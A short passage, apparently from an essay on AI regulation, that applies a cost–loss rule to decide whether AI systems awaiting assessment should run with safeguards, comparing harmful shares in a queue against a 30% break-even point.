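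The cost–loss rule suggests a default for systems waiting for an assessor. If a harmful system causes $16.7 million of harm on average and safeguards cost $5 million, requiring safeguards during the wait is worthwhile when more than 30% of the systems in the queue are harmful. In the original example 75% were harmful, so every system should have safeguards until an assessor clears it. With ten verse writers the share falls to 23%, and it would be cheaper to let systems run without safeguards in the meantime. A regulator with too few staff could apply this default separately to each group of systems, for example by requiring safeguards at once for models that pass the hacking threshold and letting verse writers wait without them.
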